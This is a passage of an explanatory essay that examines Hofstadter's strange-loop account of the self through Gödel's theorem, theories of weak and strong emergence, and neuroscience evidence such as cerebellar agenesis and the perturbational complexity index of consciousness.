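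In 1929 the Polish mathematician Mojżesz Presburger proved that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete and also decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given sentence is true. The system can prove general laws such as *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*, but its formulas can pick out only those sets of numbers that eventually repeat at a fixed interval. They can pick out the even numbers, for example, but not the primes or the squares. They also can't pick out the codes of provable formulas under a prime-power code like the one above, because those codes go on forever while becoming ever rarer. Presburger arithmetic therefore cannot describe its own proofs in this way, and it has no sentence like G.

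Robinson's Q, which the mathematician Raphael Robinson published in 1950, has both addition and multiplication but only seven axioms. It lacks induction, the principle that a property belongs to every number if it belongs to 0 and always passes from one number to the next. Without induction, Q is so weak that it cannot prove that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* for all numbers, though it can prove each particular case, such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2. Yet it can carry out any particular mechanical calculation, including checking a proof. The diagonal lemma holds in Q, so Q has a Gödel sentence and is incomplete.

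Multiplication makes this difference because, together with addition, it lets a formula describe lists of numbers of any length, and proofs and calculations are lists. Arithmetic with multiplication alone is also decidable, as the Norwegian mathematician Thoralf Skolem found at about the same time as Presburger's work. Arithmetic therefore crosses the threshold only when it has both operations.

So the threshold is real and sharp, but it depends on what a system can express and has little to do with size. The usual version of Presburger arithmetic has infinitely many axioms and remains below the threshold, while Q crosses it with seven. Adding more true sentences about addition to Presburger's system would change nothing, because the system already proves them all.

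### What this implies for brains

If brains resemble formal systems in this respect, adding neurons may be like adding axioms to Presburger arithmetic. A brain could grow without limit and still be unable to represent itself, while a much smaller one could do so with the right organisation. This counts against any version of the complexity claim that relies on the number of neurons or connections. It fits better with Hofstadter's own version, which concerns the richness of a system's concepts. In chapter 17, he says a brain passes its counterpart of the Gödel–Turing threshold when its stock of symbols becomes "extensible without any obvious limit".

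The comparison gives less support to Hofstadter's claim that a self is inevitable. In mathematics, the sentence G exists because the rules of the language allow it, whether or not anyone writes it out. But a brain needs some process to form a symbol, so a brain that could represent itself might never do so. Hofstadter's argument that animals will learn to categorise themselves may well be right, but it concerns how animals learn, and Gödel's theorem does not support it.

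Hofstadter's example of the mobile phone also poses a problem for the comparison. He uses it to explain the Gödel–Turing threshold, since the same phone can act as a camera, a word processor or a games machine depending on its software. Apart from its limited memory, a phone is as universal as a machine can be, but he doesn't suggest that it has an "I". The threshold for a self must therefore be different, and research on brains would have to establish whether they have one.

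In chapter 13, Hofstadter gives dogs the rudiments of a self, and he generally treats selfhood as a matter of degree. But in chapter 17 he says that dogs' brains are not universal and puts them below the threshold. If so, something can have a modest self without crossing the threshold. Gödel's theorem has no parallel to this, because Presburger arithmetic, which is too weak for the theorem to apply, has no partial version of the Gödel sentence G. Hofstadter could reasonably reply that crossing the threshold turns a small self into a full human one, but the threshold would then enrich an existing self rather than create one.

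### Nenu's critique

Nenu examines the comparison in the most detail. He divides strange loops into genuine and apparent ones. The Liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", forms a genuine loop, because if it is true then it is not true, and if it is not true then it is true. The loop in Escher's *Drawing Hands* is only apparent, because Escher, who drew both hands, is outside it. Nenu counts Gödel's loop as genuine and the brain's as apparent, since the neurons are also outside the loop. On this reading, Hofstadter uses a genuine loop to explain an apparent one.

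Unlike the Liar sentence, Gödel's sentence G produces no contradiction. It is true, but the system cannot prove it. The equivalence between G and its own unprovability is a theorem, whereas the hands in Escher's picture only appear to draw each other. To show that a self really acts on the brain, Hofstadter needs more than a loop that only appears to run downwards.

Nenu also argues that there is no diagonal lemma for minds. Formulas are exact, while Hofstadter's symbols overlap and can be more or less active. A formal system has infinitely many Gödel sentences, none more important than the others, while a brain has one central self-symbol. That symbol changes constantly and disappears when the person dies, whereas a Gödel sentence never changes. Nenu acknowledges that Hofstadter doesn't claim to have a psychological version of the theorem. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter warned that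 it would be "a large mistake" to carry results from logic into another field without modification. But Nenu argues that the theorem then cannot supply the missing instructions for building a self-symbol.

The word "causation" raises more problems. When Hofstadter says that the meaning of G makes it unprovable, he is giving a reason why a timeless fact holds. In a brain, events do follow one another, and the question is whether a thought can help cause what neurons do. Nenu suspects that the analogy switches from one sense of "cause" to the other. He grants that Hofstadter has a possible defence, because Hofstadter deliberately counts whatever best explains an outcome as one of its causes. But Gödel's theorem gives readers no reason to accept this broad use of the word if they don't already.

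Nenu uses a chess example to show that even the point about high-level explanation does not need Gödel. In a certain position, White has a bishop in the middle of the board, although the pawns that shut it in at the start of the game have never moved. White also still has all eight pawns, so the bishop cannot be a promoted pawn. No sequence of legal moves can therefore lead to this position. We can know this without trying out the sequences, just as we can know that G is unprovable without trying out proofs. A defender of Hofstadter can correctly point out that the chess position is not about itself, but this shows that high-level explanation can occur without self-reference.

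Nenu's most technical objection concerns Hofstadter's claim that one can infer whether a formula is provable from its meaning alone. In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that states its own provability is provable. If Hofstadter's claim held generally, any such sentence would be provable because of what it states. But Nenu cites results by the logicians Albert Visser and Lavinia Picollo, who found three formulas that each express provability. The sentence that applies the first formula to itself is provable, the one that applies the second to itself is undecidable, and the one that applies the third to itself is refutable.

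The refutable case can arise when a formula means "*x* is provable and *x* is not *h*", where *h* is the code of the sentence that applies the formula to *h*. That sentence implies that *h* differs from *h*, so the system refutes it. A consistent system doesn't prove a sentence it refutes, so adding "and *x* is not *h*" excludes no provable sentence. The formula therefore still picks out exactly the provable sentences, but the sentence that uses it to state its own provability is false.

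Hofstadter could reply that he only had well-behaved formulas in mind. The logician Martin Löb showed that Henkin's sentence is provable if the formula for provability meets certain conditions, which require, roughly, that the system can prove basic facts about its own proofs. Nenu answers that nobody could tell whether a formula meets these conditions from its symbols alone. One has to know how it was constructed, and nobody knows this about the self-symbol.

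The objection refutes Hofstadter's general claim but not his main example. The proof that G is unprovable needs only one of Löb's conditions, that whenever the system proves a sentence, it can also prove that the sentence is provable. So the meaning of a self-referring sentence sometimes determines whether it is provable, but we can tell when only by knowing the construction in detail.

### Does G refer to itself if nothing notices?

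The mathematical physicist Klaas Landsman, who reviewed *I Am a Strange Loop* for Physics Today in 2007, argued that the two loops differ in structure. In Gödel's case, the highest level of interpretation concerns the lowest, since Gödel's sentence G is about the system's own formulas and proofs. In the brain, the highest level reflects on itself, because people think about their thoughts and not about their neurons. Landsman adds that in scientific papers on neurons the highest level does reflect on a lower one, but these papers don't produce consciousness.

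Hofstadter partly anticipates this. In chapter 14 he imagines a planet whose inhabitants read the formulas of *Principia Mathematica* only as statements about themselves, such as "I am edible", and cannot conceive that they might be about numbers. He thinks humans are in a similar position because they cannot perceive their own neurons, and he makes this inability one of his two conditions for an "I". But no such inability plays a part in Gödel's proof, which works only because someone understood both readings of the formulas and the code that connects them.

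A more basic objection is that G refers to itself only under a code. If Gödel had numbered the symbols differently, the same string would still be about a certain enormous number, but that number would no longer be the string's code. The rules also operate only on the shapes of symbols, so nothing in the system detects the self-referential reading. Peano arithmetic, which adds induction to the axioms of Q, comes a little closer. It proves a formula that means, under the code, "If this system is consistent, then G". This formalizes Gödel's own argument, but the rules produce the formula in the same way as any other theorem.

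Hofstadter's best reply, in chapter 11, is that all meaning depends on such a mapping. Even the ordinary reading of *Principia Mathematica* requires people to link the mark "0" with the number zero. Gödel's code adds another link, which Hofstadter considers harder to see but no less real. He imagines a play in which a striking shop worker calls anyone who crosses the picket line scum. On opening night, the theatre's ushers are also on strike, and everyone in the audience has just crossed their picket line. The insult now applies to the audience, although the playwright didn't intend it to. In chapter 14, Hofstadter extends the idea to brains. He argues that symbols have meaning because they correspond reliably to events in the world, as the codes of provable formulas correspond to the formulas.

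This answers the complaint that G is "only" about itself under a code, because the same would be true of any sentence. It does less to answer the complaint that nothing in the system notices the second meaning. Someone outside the system noticed it in both cases, the audience in the theatre and Gödel in arithmetic. A brain has no audience, so its symbols must have their meaning without depending on an outside interpreter.

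Brains do seem able to refer to themselves without anyone interpreting a code. A hiker's idea of how far she can jump affects whether she tries to cross a stream, and if the idea is badly wrong, she gets wet and revises it. Her self-symbol is about her because of how it developed and how she uses it, whether or not anyone works out a code. A brain's reference to itself is therefore more secure than that of Gödel's sentence G, and the reasons for believing in it come from how brains, bodies and surroundings interact. Gödel's theorem gives Hofstadter a proven case of unplanned self-reference arising from parts that do not refer to themselves. This makes his account of the self easier to believe, but it is not evidence that brains work in the same way.

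## Weak and strong emergence

Hofstadter calls consciousness an "inevitable emergent consequence" of a rich stock of concepts. The meaning of this claim depends on which of two philosophical senses of "emergent" applies. A weakly emergent property follows from the parts of a system and their laws, but people find it surprising or hard to work out. Nobody could work out a strongly emergent property, even from complete knowledge of the parts and their laws. If consciousness is weakly emergent, physics already contains everything needed to produce it, whereas strong emergence would mean that nature has basic laws that physics leaves out.

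### The definitions

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau gives the most exact definition of the weak kind. He considers a system of small parts, a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next, and the external conditions, meaning the starting state and anything that later enters from outside. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and these conditions, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule repeatedly until one reaches the moment in question. Eclipses are not weakly emergent, because astronomers can predict them without calculating every state in between. Protein folding may well be, since nobody has found a similar shortcut for it.

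Bedau's definition of weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, even if no one has found them. A being with unlimited computing power could still derive a weakly emergent state only by simulating it, though it would finish sooner.

The philosopher David Chalmers defines both kinds of emergence in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), a workshop paper that became his chapter "Strong and Weak Emergence" (2006). A high-level phenomenon that arises from a low-level domain is weakly emergent if truths about it are *unexpected* given the principles of that domain, and strongly emergent if truths about it are *not deducible even in principle* from truths in that domain. Chalmers's weak emergence therefore depends partly on what people expect, whereas Bedau's does not.

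Strongly emergent properties still depend on a system's parts. Chalmers thinks that an exact copy of a person's brain would have the same experiences as the original, because a law of nature connects brain states to experiences. So the claim that enough neural complexity guarantees consciousness is compatible with both kinds of emergence. On the weak view the guarantee follows from physics, while on the strong view it is an additional law of nature.

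### A glider in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and otherwise dies. These rules don't involve shapes or movement.

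The glider is a pattern of five live cells. In this diagram, # marks a live cell and the window onto the grid stays in the same place:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

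At the start, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three each have only one live neighbour, so they die. The other three live cells each have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two dead cells, one directly above the left end of the row and one directly below its middle, each have exactly three live neighbours and come alive.

In each of the next three steps, two cells again die and two come alive. At step 4 the original shape returns, one square further down and one further right, although the cells themselves can't move. Only one square is alive both at the start and at step 4, and it was dead at step 3.

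The rule is the same everywhere on the grid, so a glider with nothing in its way will repeat this cycle forever. After 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 squares further along the diagonal. Chalmers uses gliders as his example of weak emergence because they follow from the rule, but few people would expect them from it. A lone glider does not meet Bedau's stricter definition, because we can work out its whole future from four steps without simulating the rest.

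Bedau prefers a different pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, which grows irregularly, throwing off gliders. It stops growing after 1,103 steps, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run it. Conway also proved that gliders and a few other patterns can be combined into a computer capable of any computation. It follows from Alan Turing's work on computers that no general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down, even though every step follows from the rule.

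Bedau accepts that his definition covers a great deal, perhaps even a knife's ability to slice bread. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that it covers too much. To count as weakly emergent, she ​argues, a large-scale state must also be compressible, meaning it has a description much shorter than a list of what every part is doing. This requirement fits what most people find striking about the glider, which is that "it moves one square diagonally every four steps" replaces an endless list of cell births and deaths.

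### How the chemical examples fell away

The idea of strong emergence comes from a group of mainly British writers who took their examples from chemistry and biology. In 1843 John Stuart Mill noticed that an object pushed north by one force and east by another ends up where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. Chemicals do not combine this way. Mill points out in *Of the Composition of Causes* that water has none of the distinctive properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and that sugar of lead does not taste like a mixture of its ingredients. He hoped that chemists would one day find general laws for predicting compounds, but he was certain that adding up the separate actions of a living body's ingredients would never yield the action of the body. He wrote that nobody who knew about the gelatine and fibrin in a tongue could predict from this that it would be able to taste.

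C. D. Broad developed the most careful version of the view in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), where he contrasted a clock with silver chloride. Someone who had never seen a clock could predict its behaviour from its springs and wheels and the general laws of mechanics. But so far as anyone then knew, the only way to learn the properties of silver chloride was to study samples of it. Broad did not claim to know whether this would always be so. He called a property emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts behave alone or in other combinations.

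To distinguish emergence from mere difficulty, Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who can do any calculation and see atoms. If chemistry is at bottom mechanical, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, that each molecule has three hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, and that the gas dissolves readily in water. He could also predict how ammonia would change the lining and nerves of the nose, but not that a smell would accompany those changes, let alone which smell, unless somebody told him or he had smelled it himself. Broad therefore left open whether chemical properties are emergent, but held that the laws connecting matter with smells and colours are "certainly of the emergent type".

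In 1927, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. They calculated that the atoms have less energy together than apart when their electrons have opposite spins. Broad had written that nothing known about hydrogen or oxygen separately gave any reason to expect them to combine. Heitler and London's work showed that physicists could derive a chemical bond from laws that also apply to a single atom. Molecular biologists later explained inheritance and other processes of life in much the same way. These successes removed the best examples of emergence outside the mind, leaving experiences, such as those of smell and colour, as the main candidates.

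The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that quantum mechanics also ended the movement. Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, instead attribute its decline to philosophers, who complained that the emergentists gave no good reason to accept emergence as a brute fact. Even if Hilbert and Sartenaer are right, the chemical examples still lost most of their force.

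Chemistry may still offer examples of strong emergence. Acetone and propionaldehyde, which Broad mentions, contain the same number of each kind of atom, arranged differently. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, points out that the exact quantum-mechanical description of two such compounds starts from the same mathematical expression for energy, so a calculation from that expression alone cannot tell them apart. Chalmers has a reasonable answer to such cases. He asks what follows from *all* the low-level facts, including the position of every atom, and anyone who knew those positions would know which compound was present. In his view, consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. Wilson (2024), by contrast, in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, considers some cases of consciousness plausibly weakly emergent, but argues that strongly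 emergent free will exists.

### The argument from structure and function

Broad's archangel makes it vivid that something about experience seems to resist deduction, but does not explain why it should. Chalmers offers an explanation in "Consciousness and Its Place in Nature" (2002). In slightly simplified form, he argues:

1. A physical description gives only structure and function, that is, how things are arranged and what they do.
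2. From truths about structure and function, one can deduce only more truths about structure and function.
3. Truths about what experiences are like are not only truths about structure and function.
4. Therefore nobody could deduce what experiences are like from a physical description, however complete.

Physicists describe an electron's charge, for example, by how strongly it attracts and repels other charges. From many such facts one can deduce how a nerve cell fires or how an arm moves. Chalmers supports the third step with the thought experiment of a colour-blind scientist who knows every physical fact about the brain, yet apparently could not deduce what it is like to see red. He also finds it coherent to imagine a zombie world, physically identical to this one but without experience.

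Critics of the first step say there may be more to matter than structure and function. In the 1920s Bertrand Russell argued that physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is like in itself. If matter's inner nature has something to do with experience, a being who knew that nature might be able to deduce experience after all. This is a serious possibility, but it does little to support the view that consciousness comes simply from complexity, because consciousness would then depend on the brain's material as well as its organisation. Other critics hope that future physics will go beyond structure and function. Chalmers's defenders expect physicists to describe any new particle or field by what it does, as they describe the known ones, though nobody can be sure before such a theory exists.

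The second step faces apparent counterexamples. No single water molecule is liquid, yet the way water molecules attract and slide past each other explains why water is liquid. But liquidity is also a matter of structure and function, because being liquid means flowing and taking the shape of a container. It is hard to find an example that avoids this answer without already assuming something about experience.

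The third step is the most controversial, and some philosophers deny it. They think that once scientists have explained how people tell colours apart, remember them, react to them and talk about them, nothing about seeing colours will be left to explain. If something still seems to be left, they say, that is an illusion that brain science could also explain. Chalmers would object that such an illusion is itself an experience, because things seem a certain way to the person who has it. His opponents reply that "seeming" is just another function, such as forming a judgement, and neither side has persuaded the other.

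Many critics of strong emergence argue from history. Heat once appeared to be a fluid, but physicists discovered that it is the motion of molecules. Life appeared to need a special ingredient, which the biologist Hans Driesch called an entelechy, but biologists found that it does not. The critics expect science to explain experience too, and say that a philosopher's failure to imagine an explanation is poor evidence that there is none.

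Chalmers and others who reject the comparison reply that these explanations succeeded because heat and life were matters of function. In *Emergence*, an anthology he edited with Paul Humphreys, Bedau describes a test by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim that illustrates this. To reduce a property, one defines it by what it does, finds what does this at the lower level, and then explains how. Heat melts ice, expands mercury and passes from hot things to cold ones, and moving molecules do all of this. Living things grow, repair themselves and reproduce, and chemistry explains how. Kim thinks that consciousness and the felt qualities of experience are the only properties that might fail the test.

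Physicists' explanation of heat left out how warmth feels. They could set the feeling aside because it happens in the person touching the stove, not in the stove. Broad insisted that felt temperature is a different kind of thing from motion, however closely the two go together. An explanation of experience cannot leave out the feeling, because the feeling is what it has to explain.

The critics can answer that this division between function and feeling is clearer in hindsight. Mill was certain about the tongue, but he was at least half wrong. Biologists now know how sugar molecules attach to proteins on the tongue's taste cells and set off signals to the brain, so they can explain how a tongue *detects* sugar in terms of what the tongue is made of. They have not explained why sugar tastes the way it does. Mill did not separate these two questions, and perhaps people today are also combining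 questions that later scientists will separate.

That is a good reason for caution, but Broad's record is evidence for the other side. Before physicists had explained the chemical bond, he distinguished chemistry, which he allowed that science might explain, from smell, which he thought it could not. Science has since explained the chemistry but not the smell. The comparison with heat and life shows that confident claims about what science can't explain have failed before, but it doesn't show how science would explain experience. Nor does it refute the third step of the argument, though that step remains unproved.

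Someone who accepts the whole argument can still resist strong emergence by holding that an experience is a brain process, even though nobody could deduce this from a description of the process. On this view, people have two very different ways of thinking about one thing, so no extra law is necessary. Chalmers replies that other scientific identities can be deduced. For example, someone who knew all the physical facts about the stuff in rivers, and knew what people mean by "water", could deduce that water is H₂O. His opponents have to say that experience is the exception, which is possible but needs some independent support.

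If experience is strongly emergent, it is hard to say what effects it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* says strong emergentists usually give emergent properties new powers over their parts, which conflicts with causal closure. Bedau finds such powers "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no flourishing scientific research that needs them. Chalmers's definition does not require them, and he allows that experience might be a new quality with no influence on matter, which is the no-effects claim. He also mentions the idea that consciousness plays a part in quantum measurement, where it could have effects, and regards the question as wide open. A weak emergentist avoids this difficulty, because a weakly emergent state consists of what the parts are doing and can have effects through them.

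### Why Hofstadter is a weak emergentist

Hofstadter often writes as if he believes in strong emergence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he describes a strange loop in the brain as an interaction in which "the top level reaches back down towards the bottom level and influences it". He also suggests there that a high-level view of the brain might explain things that lower levels cannot, "not even in principle". Chalmers defines strong emergence in nearly the same words.

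But Hofstadter denies that he is rejecting reductionism. He has no doubt that "a totally reductionistic but incomprehensible explanation of the brain exists", and thinks the difficulty is putting it into terms people can understand. In chapter 3 of *I Am a Strange Loop*, he stresses that when a large pattern determines what happens, no extra force is at work and the local laws of physics account for everything. An archangel who knew those laws and the state of every particle in a brain could therefore predict all its behaviour without using the word "thought". This makes Hofstadter a weak emergentist about what brains do.

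Hofstadter's remark about explanation fits this classification if explaining means more than predicting. The archangel's prediction would be too long and detailed to show anyone *why* a person changed their mind, just as a list of dying cells doesn't show why a glider reached a certain square. His "not even in principle" is still stronger than he needs. He supports it with Gödel's sentence G, whose unprovability follows from the formal system's own axioms and rules, so the example gives no reason to think that facts about thoughts don't follow from facts about neurons.

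Hofstadter's idea that the top level influences the levels below it can also be read in a way that is compatible with physics. In the Game of Life, a small pattern called an "eater" destroys gliders that run into it and then recovers its shape. Saying that the eater destroyed the glider is true and useful, but each cell died because of its number of live neighbours, and the eater added nothing to that rule. Bedau accepts this weak form of downward causation, in which a large-scale state acts only through its parts. If physics accounts for everything that happens, Hofstadter's top level can have no stronger influence than this.

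Hofstadter gives a similar example in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he describes a computer system that slows down badly once about 35 people are using it, although no programmer wrote the number 35 into it. Chalmers discusses this case in a note that he wrote as a student in 1990 and appended to his later paper. He says that one could deduce the number from the workings of the system, perhaps with great difficulty, and that it is emergent because the designers did not aim for it. In the same note he suggests that evolution may have selected for intelligence and produced "raw consciousness" as a by-product. "Emergent" then means almost the same as "by-product", but only in the sense that nobody aimed at the result. A by-product in this sense can still have effects, as the slowdown and the sound of a heart do.

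A strong emergentist can accept all of this as an account of behaviour and say that it leaves out the smell of ammonia. In Hofstadter's airport example, Broad's archangel could follow the events in the traveller's nose through every neuron and symbol and predict that the traveller will turn round and buy a cinnamon bun. On Broad's view, the archangel would still not know what the bun smells like, or that it smells of anything. He would need a further law connecting active symbols to the smell, and Hofstadter does not provide one.

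Hofstadter would say that he needs no such law, because the smell *is* the activity of the symbols. But his comparison with a racing car's power doesn't support this, because an engineer can calculate the power from the engine's design, while Hofstadter has no comparable way to derive smells from symbols. In *I Am a Strange Loop* he likens the study of thinking to the study of heat, with neurons in the place of molecules. This comparison works well for what thoughts do but not for what experiences feel like, because the motion of molecules explains every part of heat except the feeling of warmth.

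## Whether dense neural interconnection is enough for consciousness

Researchers can look for the brain states that accompany experience even if nobody can deduce experience from a description of a brain. People can say afterwards whether they experienced anything, so the claim that enough neural complexity guarantees consciousness can be tested, at least in humans. In the simplest version of the claim, complexity means dense interconnection, and a brain becomes conscious once enough of its neurons have enough links to one another.

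Several observations seem to support the idea that dense neural interconnection is enough for consciousness. Connections in a child's brain multiply during the early years, when the child also begins to notice, remember and talk about more. Animals with large, heavily connected brains behave in ways that suggest a richer inner life than a worm's. During deep sleep and under most general anaesthetics, distant parts of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stop communicating as they do in waking life.

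The evidence from sleep and anaesthesia is the strongest. Evidence from child development is weaker because children gain language and memory along with neural connections, and either could explain why they report more as they grow. Comparisons between species are weaker still. According to the review *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, the notion that one mammal's brain is more complex than another's is itself problematic.

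### The cerebellum

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Only 16 billion of them, or 19 per cent, are in the cerebral cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Nearly all the others, about 69 billion, are in the cerebellum, a fist-sized structure at the back of the skull that helps to time and coordinate movement. Across mammals, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports about four extra neurons in the cerebellum for every extra one in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the African elephant brain, three times the human total, with 251 billion of them in the cerebellum.

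Cerebellar neurons also have many connections. A single Purkinje cell, the type that carries signals out of the cerebellum's surface layer, can receive input through more than 100,000 connections. If dense interconnection were enough for consciousness, the cerebellum should contribute a great deal to a person's experience.

A few people are born without a cerebellum. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant who saw doctors about back pain and a 70-year-old retired mechanic who came to hospital with headaches. Scans showed that neither had any cerebellar tissue. The accountant had poor balance all her life and had broken bones in falls. The mechanic's speech was badly slurred, and his mother had taken him out of school after the fifth grade. But both could describe their symptoms and their childhoods, and nobody suggested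 that either lacked consciousness.

An older case caused a dispute about how well such people can live. A man known as H.C. died in London in 1939, aged 76, and dissection revealed only a small nodule where most of his cerebellum should have been. The neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein argued in 1994 that stories of H.C.'s normal movement were a myth. Boyd (2010), in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*, published papers from his family's garage, including a death certificate that listed H.C. as a manual labourer. When H.C. entered hospital at 67, a neurologist noted slow, slurred speech and limited general knowledge, but a fair memory for events in his own life.

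Every well-studied person without a cerebellum has had both motor and cognitive impairments, according to *Small but Mighty*, a 2024 article on myths about the cerebellum. *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (2018) reports that one such woman, aged 26, failed to learn simple associations between a signal and a movement and had trouble judging time. So the cerebellum contributes to movement and cognition, but it has little to do with whether a person is conscious.

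The cases show that consciousness doesn't need a cerebellum, but they don't rule out that the cerebellum has some experience of its own that it cannot report. A defender of the simple version who claimed this would have to posit a second conscious subject in nearly every person, with no evidence except the theory itself. A more plausible explanation is that the cerebellum is organised differently from the cortex. Signals mostly pass through the cerebellum in one direction, and its many small modules work largely independently, whereas areas of the cortex constantly send signals back and forth.

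### The same wiring without experience

Dense interconnection alone is not enough for consciousness, even within the cortex, because dreamless sleep and anaesthesia stop experience but leave the wiring in place. Someone who attributes consciousness to interconnection can instead argue that it depends on how much the neurons are using their connections.

Seizures count against that version too. In a generalised seizure, huge numbers of neurons across both halves of the brain fire together, and the person usually loses consciousness. The neurons interact over long distances, but they are nearly all doing the same thing.

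Researchers have seen both kinds of failure in one sleeping brain. In *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) describe a volunteer whose cortex they stimulated with a magnetic pulse. When the volunteer was awake, the pulse set off a chain of responses in many areas, each with its own timing. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused only a brief response near the stimulated spot. A stronger pulse did spread across the sleeping cortex, but as one large wave that kept many areas active together for a few hundred milliseconds.

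*General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, a study of rats, suggests that complex cortical responses break down under anaesthesia because neurons seem to fall silent briefly after an electrical pulse, as they do in sleep. A neuron that goes quiet no matter what its neighbours are doing cannot pass on anything specific about them, so very little information gets through even though the connections remain.

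### Integration and variety

In 1994 the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a definition of neural complexity that fits these findings. They started from two features of experience. Any experience differs from an enormous number of others the person might have had, but it is also unified, so nobody sees the colour of a ball separately from its shape. They thought that a brain that supports experience must likewise have many possible states and work as one system.

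Complexity in Tononi and Edelman's sense is high somewhere between independence and perfect coordination. It is low for the static on an untuned television, which has plenty of variety but whose dots flicker independently. It is also low for a screen that flashes between solid black and solid white, which is perfectly coordinated but has only two states.

Their measure uses mutual information, the amount one learns about the state of one thing by finding out the state of another. One divides the brain into a part and everything else, calculates the mutual information between the two, and then, as *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* explains, averages over the possible parts. The result is zero for the static and at most one bit for the flashing screen, where knowing one half reveals only whether the other is black or white.

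This is clear in principle but unworkable as a bedside test, because even 60 recording sites can be divided in two in more than 500 million billion ways. Researchers who wanted to measure complexity in patients needed a shortcut.

### The perturbational complexity index

Casali and colleagues developed the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They stimulate the cortex and measure how complex its response is, rather than observing the brain's spontaneous activity.

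1. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which induces an electric current in a small area of cortex. The researchers repeat this a couple of hundred times.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the electrical response, an electroencephalogram (EEG), for about 300 milliseconds after each pulse. Averaging the recordings removes most activity that has nothing to do with the pulse.
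3. A computer model estimates where in the cortex the signals came from, and a statistical test picks out the places and times at which the response clearly exceeds the background.
4. The result is a large table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if that place was responding at that moment and 0 if not.
5. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many different patterns the table contains.
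6. Dividing by the count one would expect from a random table with the same proportion of 1s gives the PCI.

The compression step uses a method by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv. It cuts a string of digits into chunks, each of them the shortest one that has not yet occurred. Sixteen zeros in a row make just two chunks, a single 0 and then fifteen more that only repeat it. The string 0101010101010101 makes three. But 0001101001000101, which is equally long, breaks up into 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and a leftover 101, which makes six. If a table has *L* entries and *c* chunks, then

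PCI = *c* × log₂*L* / (*L* × *H*)

where *H* depends on the proportion *p* of 1s: *H* = −*p* log₂*p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). A very large random table would score about 1.

A response that stays in one place leaves most of the table empty, so the table compresses well and the PCI is low. If the whole cortex responds in unison, the table is full but repetitive, so the PCI is also low. Only a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place gives a high value. Random noise would also be hard to compress, so the researchers use a pulse and keep only the activity it reliably causes.

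Casali and colleagues calculated the index for 208 sessions with 52 people, some of whom had taken part in earlier studies. Thirty-two were healthy and 20 had severe brain injuries. Of the healthy people, 24 lost consciousness in sleep or under one of three anaesthetics.

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
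| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Vegetative state (awake but showing no awareness) | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recently emerged from that state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost wholly paralysed) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

No healthy person scored below 0.44 on the index when awake or above 0.31 when unconscious. The locked-in patients, who could communicate only with vertical eye movements, scored as high as healthy people, so the index does not just measure the ability to move. It does not just measure wakefulness either, since one volunteer scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking.

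The groups were small, and the researchers called their study hypothesis-generating. In a later, larger study, *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) began with 150 people who could confirm whether they had been conscious, and found a cutoff that separated every conscious condition from every unconscious one. They then applied the cutoff to patients who could not communicate. It classified 94.7 per cent of the 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious, along with nine of the 43 patients in a vegetative state. These nine may have experiences that they cannot express, or the index may have been wrong about them.

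*Thermodynamics of consciousness* (Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed recordings of 15 healthy people, of whom five had received xenon, five propofol and five ketamine. All were unresponsive, but the people on ketamine later described vivid, dream-like experiences. Their PCI stayed about as high as in wakefulness, while it fell in the other two groups. This is good evidence that PCI tracks experience rather than responsiveness, though only five people received ketamine.

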